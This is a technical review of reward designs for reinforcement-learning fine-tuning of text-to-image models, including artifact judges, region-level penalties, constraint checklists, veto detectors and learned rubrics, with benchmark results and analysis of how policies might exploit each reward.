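Training discourages a flaw only if the reward measures it, so most remedies add a measurement that the faithfulness reward lacks. But each added measurement is another proxy that the policy is trained to maximize. Some fixes are narrower. A KL penalty limits the loss of image quality, glyph-level rewards catch malformed letters, and dependency checklists give no credit for a ball's colour when the ball is missing. None of the three checks whether a giraffe has a fifth leg or whether the image includes a toy horse that the prompt ruled out.

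### Scoring malformed objects

Detectors and fine-tuned judges usually give a clean object and a deformed one the same score. To separate them, Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward, which asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is

r = p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

where p_yes and p_no are the model's probabilities for the two answers. Hong and colleagues don't retrain the model. They improve the question instead, using about 200 generated images with human labels:

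1. The model answers the current question for each labelled image.
2. A language model looks at some of the wrong answers and describes what the question fails to cover.
3. It writes new versions of the question.
4. A program tests every version on the labelled images, keeps the best ones and starts again.

The first version was one short sentence about artifacts that look unrealistic. An optimised version covered lighting, object placement and blending errors, and included an instruction for the model to disregard deliberate styles and surreal elements.

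On the 202 pairs of clean and defective images, ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 and the defective one higher in 39, with two ties. That is 80% if a tie counts as half, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the next best. The 80% is probably too high if the pairs overlap with the images Hong and colleagues used to improve the question.

The low number of ties matters for training. Grounding DINO scored both pictures of a bird above scissors 1.0, while ArtifactReward scored the clean one 0.84 and the defective one 0.48. When the two rewards are used together, the update can favour the clean picture even if every image in the rollout group passes the detector.

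Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to several existing rewards and retrained Janus-Pro with each combination. The table shows GPT-4o's realism scores on WISE.

| Reward | 1B model | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| Detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
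| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |

The 7-billion-parameter model gives the most useful comparison. Training it with the detector reward alone made its images less realistic than the original model's, and adding ArtifactReward made them more realistic than the original's. WISE's score for consistency with the prompt rose from 0.291 to 0.315 for the smaller model and stayed at about 0.445 for the larger one, so faithfulness didn't fall. GPT-4o, which scored the images, wasn't part of the reward, so the gains don't come simply from using ArtifactReward for both training and scoring. But GPT-4o is also a vision-language model and may make some of the same mistakes as ArtifactReward, and the evidence for fewer duplicated limbs comes from sample images rather than a human count.

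A policy could exploit a judge that ranks the wrong image higher in about one pair in five. When all the images in a group pass the detector, ArtifactReward alone determines which ones the update reinforces. The policy could raise its score by avoiding details that are easy to get wrong, for example by drawing a cow far away or a hand in a pocket. It could also make a deformity look deliberate, because the question makes an exception for surreal elements. Hong and colleagues don't report either behaviour.

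### Penalizing only the damaged area

A single artifact score lowers the advantage of the entire image, including the parts that have no defects. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, tried to direct the penalty at the defect.

Zhang and colleagues had 112 annotators draw boxes around the defects in 30,096 images from four recent generators. Each box marks either an artifact, such as fused fingers, or a mismatch with the prompt, such as a third cat when the prompt asked for two. About a quarter of the images had no defects. They then used Gemini 3 Pro to give each defect an importance score from 1 to 100, and fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B to produce the boxes and scores by itself.

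During training, every location in the image gets its own reward:

r(h, w) = R − σ · (0.5 · W_art(h, w) + 0.05 · W_mis(h, w))

R is UnifiedReward's score for the whole image, and σ is the standard deviation of that score within the rollout group. W_art is the importance of the worst artifact box covering the location, divided by 100, or 0 if no such box covers it. W_mis is defined the same way for mismatches. The trainer computes a separate advantage for each location by comparing it with the same location in the group's other images.

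Suppose an image scores one standard deviation above its group's mean but has a deformed hand with an importance of 80. Inside the hand's box, the penalty is 0.4 standard deviations, so the update reinforces the hand less than the rest of the picture. For a mismatch with the prompt of equal importance, the penalty is only 0.04. Zhang and colleagues made this penalty smaller because mismatch boxes cover almost ten times as much area on average. The update therefore only slightly discourages any one mismatched spot, and R probably still supplies much of the pressure towards faithfulness.

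FLUX.1-dev was trained for 500 steps and tested on DrawBench. One measure, a classifier's probability that an image is a real photograph, averaged 0.211 for the original model. Training on UnifiedReward alone lowered it to 0.149, while adding the boxes raised it to 0.228. Four other measures also improved, mostly by very little. DeQA, for example, went from 0.876 to 0.877 on the scale used here, and HPSv3 from 11.75 to 12.14.

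The difference between 0.149 and 0.228 is good evidence that the boxes counteract a drift away from realistic images. The evidence that all five measures improve is weaker, because Zhang and colleagues tried three penalty settings and only this one improved all five.

The defect detector also makes many mistakes. It reported an artifact in 44% of the test images in which the annotators had marked none, and a mismatch in 27% of those in which they had marked no mismatch. Some of these cases are debatable, because a new set of annotators also found artifacts in 23% of the supposedly clean images and mismatches in 18%. But a policy learns from the detector's errors too. If the detector often draws boxes around normal hands, the policy gets a higher reward for hiding hands than for drawing them well.

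### Pairing faithfulness with a preference reward

An image without defects can still be pale and dull. Preference rewards measure some of the appeal such an image lacks, and adding one to the checklist greatly improved FLUX.2-dev's win rate.

The two scores can't be added directly because their scales differ. Suppose the standard deviation within a rollout group is 0.1 for the checklist scores and 1.0 for the preference scores. An image two standard deviations above average on the checklist gains 0.2 points, but a preference score 0.2 standard deviations below average cancels that gain. The update would then depend almost entirely on how the images look.

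In the *Arena-T2I Hard* experiments, Ban and colleagues normalised each reward separately before adding them:

A = w_c · (c − mean(c)) / std(c) + w_p · (p − mean(p)) / std(p)

where c is the checklist score, p is the preference score and the w's are weights. Both rewards now have the same spread within the group. This is how they trained FLUX.1-dev on the checklist and PickScore together, the run that improved both scores. Faithfulness rose even more than with the checklist alone, so the preference reward did more than strike a compromise between the two goals.

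Separate normalisation exaggerates small differences when the images in a group have nearly equal scores. Suppose 23 images satisfy all 18 questions and the 24th gets one "no". Its checklist advantage is −4.8, the same as if it had failed every question, and the "no" may be the judge's mistake. In their later work on FLUX.2-dev, Ban and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation over a batch of 1,152 images from 48 prompts. If that standard deviation is 0.2, one wrong answer lowers the normalised score by only 0.28.

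Adding the rewards together also lets a gain in one offset a loss in the other, so a policy can leave out a requested object if the picture becomes attractive enough. The preference reward has exploits of its own, including the garbled lettering and unwanted photorealism in FLUX.2-dev's images.

### Asking what should be absent

Ordinary checklist questions seldom cover extra objects, so Ban and colleagues added a constraint checklist to penalize them. On this checklist, "yes" means that the image contains nothing it shouldn't.

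Gemini 3.1 Pro first classifies each training prompt by how much freedom the user has given the image generator. It labelled about 3,100 of the 10,000 prompts strict, 4,400 neutral and 2,400 open. "Cat in red moccasins" is open, because the user would probably accept a garden or a rug as the setting. A request for a pixel-art spaceship with no background is strict.

For a strict prompt, Gemini then writes one question for each thing the prompt explicitly rules out, questions about the background and style if the prompt specifies them, and a general question about prominent objects or decoration that the user didn't request. The constraint reward is the share of these questions that the judge answers "yes", and it counts only for strict prompts.

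The table shows how often the trained FLUX.2-dev beat the original, according to two automatic graders. Every run also used the ordinary checklist and a preference reward, either PickScore or the model trained on Arena votes.

| Constraint questions | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Arena model | Gemini 3.5 Flash, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena model | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
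| On every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 49.9% |
| On strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |

In all four comparisons, limiting the constraint questions to strict prompts gave better results than using them on every prompt. The benefit over having no constraint questions is less certain, since it was about five to seven points in two comparisons and under half a point in the other two. Ban and colleagues also used 791 prompts from MMRB2, a public benchmark, to test the versions trained with the Arena model. The win rate was 55.6% without constraint questions, 49.9% with them on every prompt and 56.3% with them on strict prompts only. They suggest that the gains were smaller because these prompts are simpler.

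For Ideogram-4, the other generator trained, constraint questions raised the win rate against the original model from 40.1% to 55.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, and from 57.9% to 62.3% with GPT-5.4. The version trained without the questions was therefore worse than the original model by Gemini's grading but better by GPT-5.4's.

A policy can exploit a constraint checklist by drawing the requested objects on a blank white background. Such an image can get full marks on both the constraint checklist and the ordinary one, whereas a completely blank image would lose nearly all its marks on the ordinary one. Something like this happened when the constraint questions applied to every prompt, and in one example the background became flat white. Restricting the questions to strict prompts removes this incentive for other prompts, but a policy can still strip harmless detail from images for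 strict prompts.

The restriction depends on the labels being right. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with Gemini's labels on whether a prompt was strict for 89.5% of them. They labelled 20 of Gemini's 120 strict prompts as neutral or open, and 22 of the other prompts as strict. The rule also doesn't cover constraints in neutral prompts. If a neutral prompt includes "no people", a crowd in the image doesn't lower the reward unless the ordinary checklist has a question about it.

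### Cancelling the reward for a known exploit

Constraint questions don't cover everything that a preference reward encourages. Ban and colleagues found garbled lettering and a drift towards photorealism in their trained model, then wrote a detector for each that uses the checklist judge's answers.

The judge evaluates one image at a time for the lettering detector. For the photorealism detector, it compares the policy's image with the original model's image for the same prompt and picks the one that looks more photographic. Each pair is judged in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second image. The photorealism detector applies only when the prompt specifies a style that isn't photographic.

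The detectors act as vetoes. If z is the normalised preference score, the policy receives

z′ = z − v · max(z, 0)

where v is 1 if any applicable detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. A detected exploit therefore turns a score of +1.5 into 0 but leaves a score of −0.5 unchanged. An image without exploits keeps the score it already had, so avoiding the exploit earns nothing extra. The total reward is z′ plus the normalised scores from the two checklists, with equal weights.

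The alternative is to add the detectors' approval as another score. If 80% of the images in a batch pass, a pass is worth +0.5 after normalisation and a failure −2.0.

| Image | Preference score | With the veto | With approval added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, clean lettering | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Attractive, garbled lettering | +1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Plain, no lettering | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
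| Plain, garbled lettering | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

Adding the detector's approval to the reward penalizes garbled text more severely, but it also rewards passing the detector by any means. A policy can collect the bonus by removing all lettering, including signs that belong in the scene, or by making every illustration less realistic than the original. The veto offers no such bonus, but it only removes the gain from an above-average preference score. The attractive image with garbled text still ranks above the plain one, and garbling isn't penalized in an image whose preference score is already below average.

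Ban and colleagues compared both methods with a version that had no detectors:

| Detectors | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Arena model | Gemini 3.5 Flash, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena model | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| Approval added | 52.6% | 41.9% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| Veto | 63.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 58.5% |

Adding the detectors' approval to the reward lowered the win rate by 9 to 20 points compared with using no detectors. This is strong evidence that the veto works better than the additive version. But the run with the veto did slightly worse than the run without detectors in three of the four comparisons, so these results don't show that detectors improve the generator overall.

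The veto did change what the model was good at. Faithfulness was the main reason for 16% of its wins, compared with 9% without detectors, and clean text was the main reason for 9%, compared with 3%. The version without detectors won more often on composition. Ban and colleagues also averaged the weights of the two trained models, and the resulting model beat both. As judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, its win rate was 66.0% using the Arena model and 62.6% using PickScore.

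The veto's main limitation for faithfulness rewards is that it protects only the preference score. Suppose the checklist judge mistakes a red apple for the requested ball. Neither detector checks for apples, so the image keeps its preference score. Even if garbled text in the same image triggered the veto, the image would keep full checklist credit for the ball. Ban and colleagues could in principle cancel checklist credit in the same way, but they would need a detector for each kind of false pass, and the checklist judge would have to detect its own mistakes.

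Detectors also cover only known exploits. A policy that can no longer increase its reward through photorealism might shift to glossy 3D rendering, and the comparison with the original image wouldn't detect this unless the judge rated the result as more photographic. Finding the next exploit requires another review of failed images.

### Replacing the preference score with written rules

A preference model returns only a number, so it is hard to tell what the model has rewarded. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) replaced that number with a weighted list of written rules, learned from just 256 pairs of images with human preferences.

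A vision-language model looks at each pair, explains why people might have preferred one image, and turns the explanation into general rules. The judge then scores both images on every rule, using its probability for "yes". A logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the human choices:

P(people prefer image A) = 1 / (1 + e^−D), with D = Σⱼ wⱼ · (sⱼ(A) − sⱼ(B))

Here sⱼ is the score for rule j and wⱼ is its weight. The regression also penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes the weights of redundant rules to zero. Kao and colleagues keep only rules with positive weights, so following a rule never lowers the reward. They then collect the pairs that the list still ranks wrongly, have the model propose rules for them, and repeat.

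On MMRB2, the rules raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 26.5% to 62.5% when it scored images one at a time. Most of that gain comes from breaking ties. If a tie counts as half correct, the judge's accuracy was already 58.0% without the rules. Ranking therefore improved only modestly, but fewer ties are useful in themselves for training.

Kao and colleagues then used the rules to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO. The table compares the rules with two preference models on TIIF-Bench and on UniGenBench++, another benchmark of how well images match their prompts.

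| Reward | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Rules from HPSv3 data | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
| PickScore | 68.3 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| Rules from PickScore data | 70.8 | 69.0 | 62.4 | 67.7 |

The rules did better than the corresponding preference model on every test. For example, when the prompt asked for a chef's hat behind a snowball, the policy trained on HPSv3 added a person, while the policy trained on the rules drew only the hat and the snowball.

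Some of the advantage comes from having written rules, however they are selected. Kao and colleagues used the same judge to test AutoRule, an earlier method that extracts rules from explanations without the weighted selection, and their rules beat it by only 0.4 to 3.7 points. Not every skill improved. With the rules from HPSv3 data, the score for relations in TIIF-Bench's long prompts fell from 73.5 to 69.8, and grammar in UniGenBench++'s short prompts fell from 62.3 to 58.6.

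Written rules make exploitation easier to diagnose, since a developer can see which rule's score has risen and look at the images behind it. But they don't prevent exploitation. The same list applies to every prompt, so a trick that satisfies a heavily weighted rule raises the reward whatever the prompt. And if the votes rarely penalize missing objects, the regression may give little weight to a rule about them.

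### What people preferred

Kao and colleagues had 30 people choose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. One image came from the original model, and the other three came from policies trained on a preference model, on AutoRule's rules and on the new rules. People chose the image from the new rules 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The published margin of error, about four points, is close to what 600 independent choices would give, but the choices cover only 20 prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

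Ban and colleagues had much broader human evidence because they could enter their models in Arena, where the public votes blind and each model gets a chess-style rating. The version of FLUX.2-dev with averaged weights scored 1,202, up from 1,133 for the original. That 69-point gain corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. The version trained without detectors had already gained 57.5 points, and the 11.5-point difference between the two versions is within the margin of error of about 13 points on each rating. Ideogram-4 gained about 20 points from training without detectors, only slightly more than its own margin of error.

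These votes confirm that training on a combination of rewards can produce images that people like better, which matters because the automatic graders often disagreed. They are weaker evidence about each remedy, since Ban and colleagues report no public ratings for versions without the constraint questions or with the additive detectors. The votes also measured overall appeal, so they do not establish that the images follow their prompts more closely.

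All six researchers list an affiliation with Arena Intelligence, the company behind the leaderboard. Their preference model was trained on votes from the same site, so it had learned the tastes of the kind of people who later judged the results. That is reasonable for a product built for those users, but a test with different people would be more independent. Ban and colleagues also report results from a single random seed, so a difference of a point or two between their training runs could be chance.
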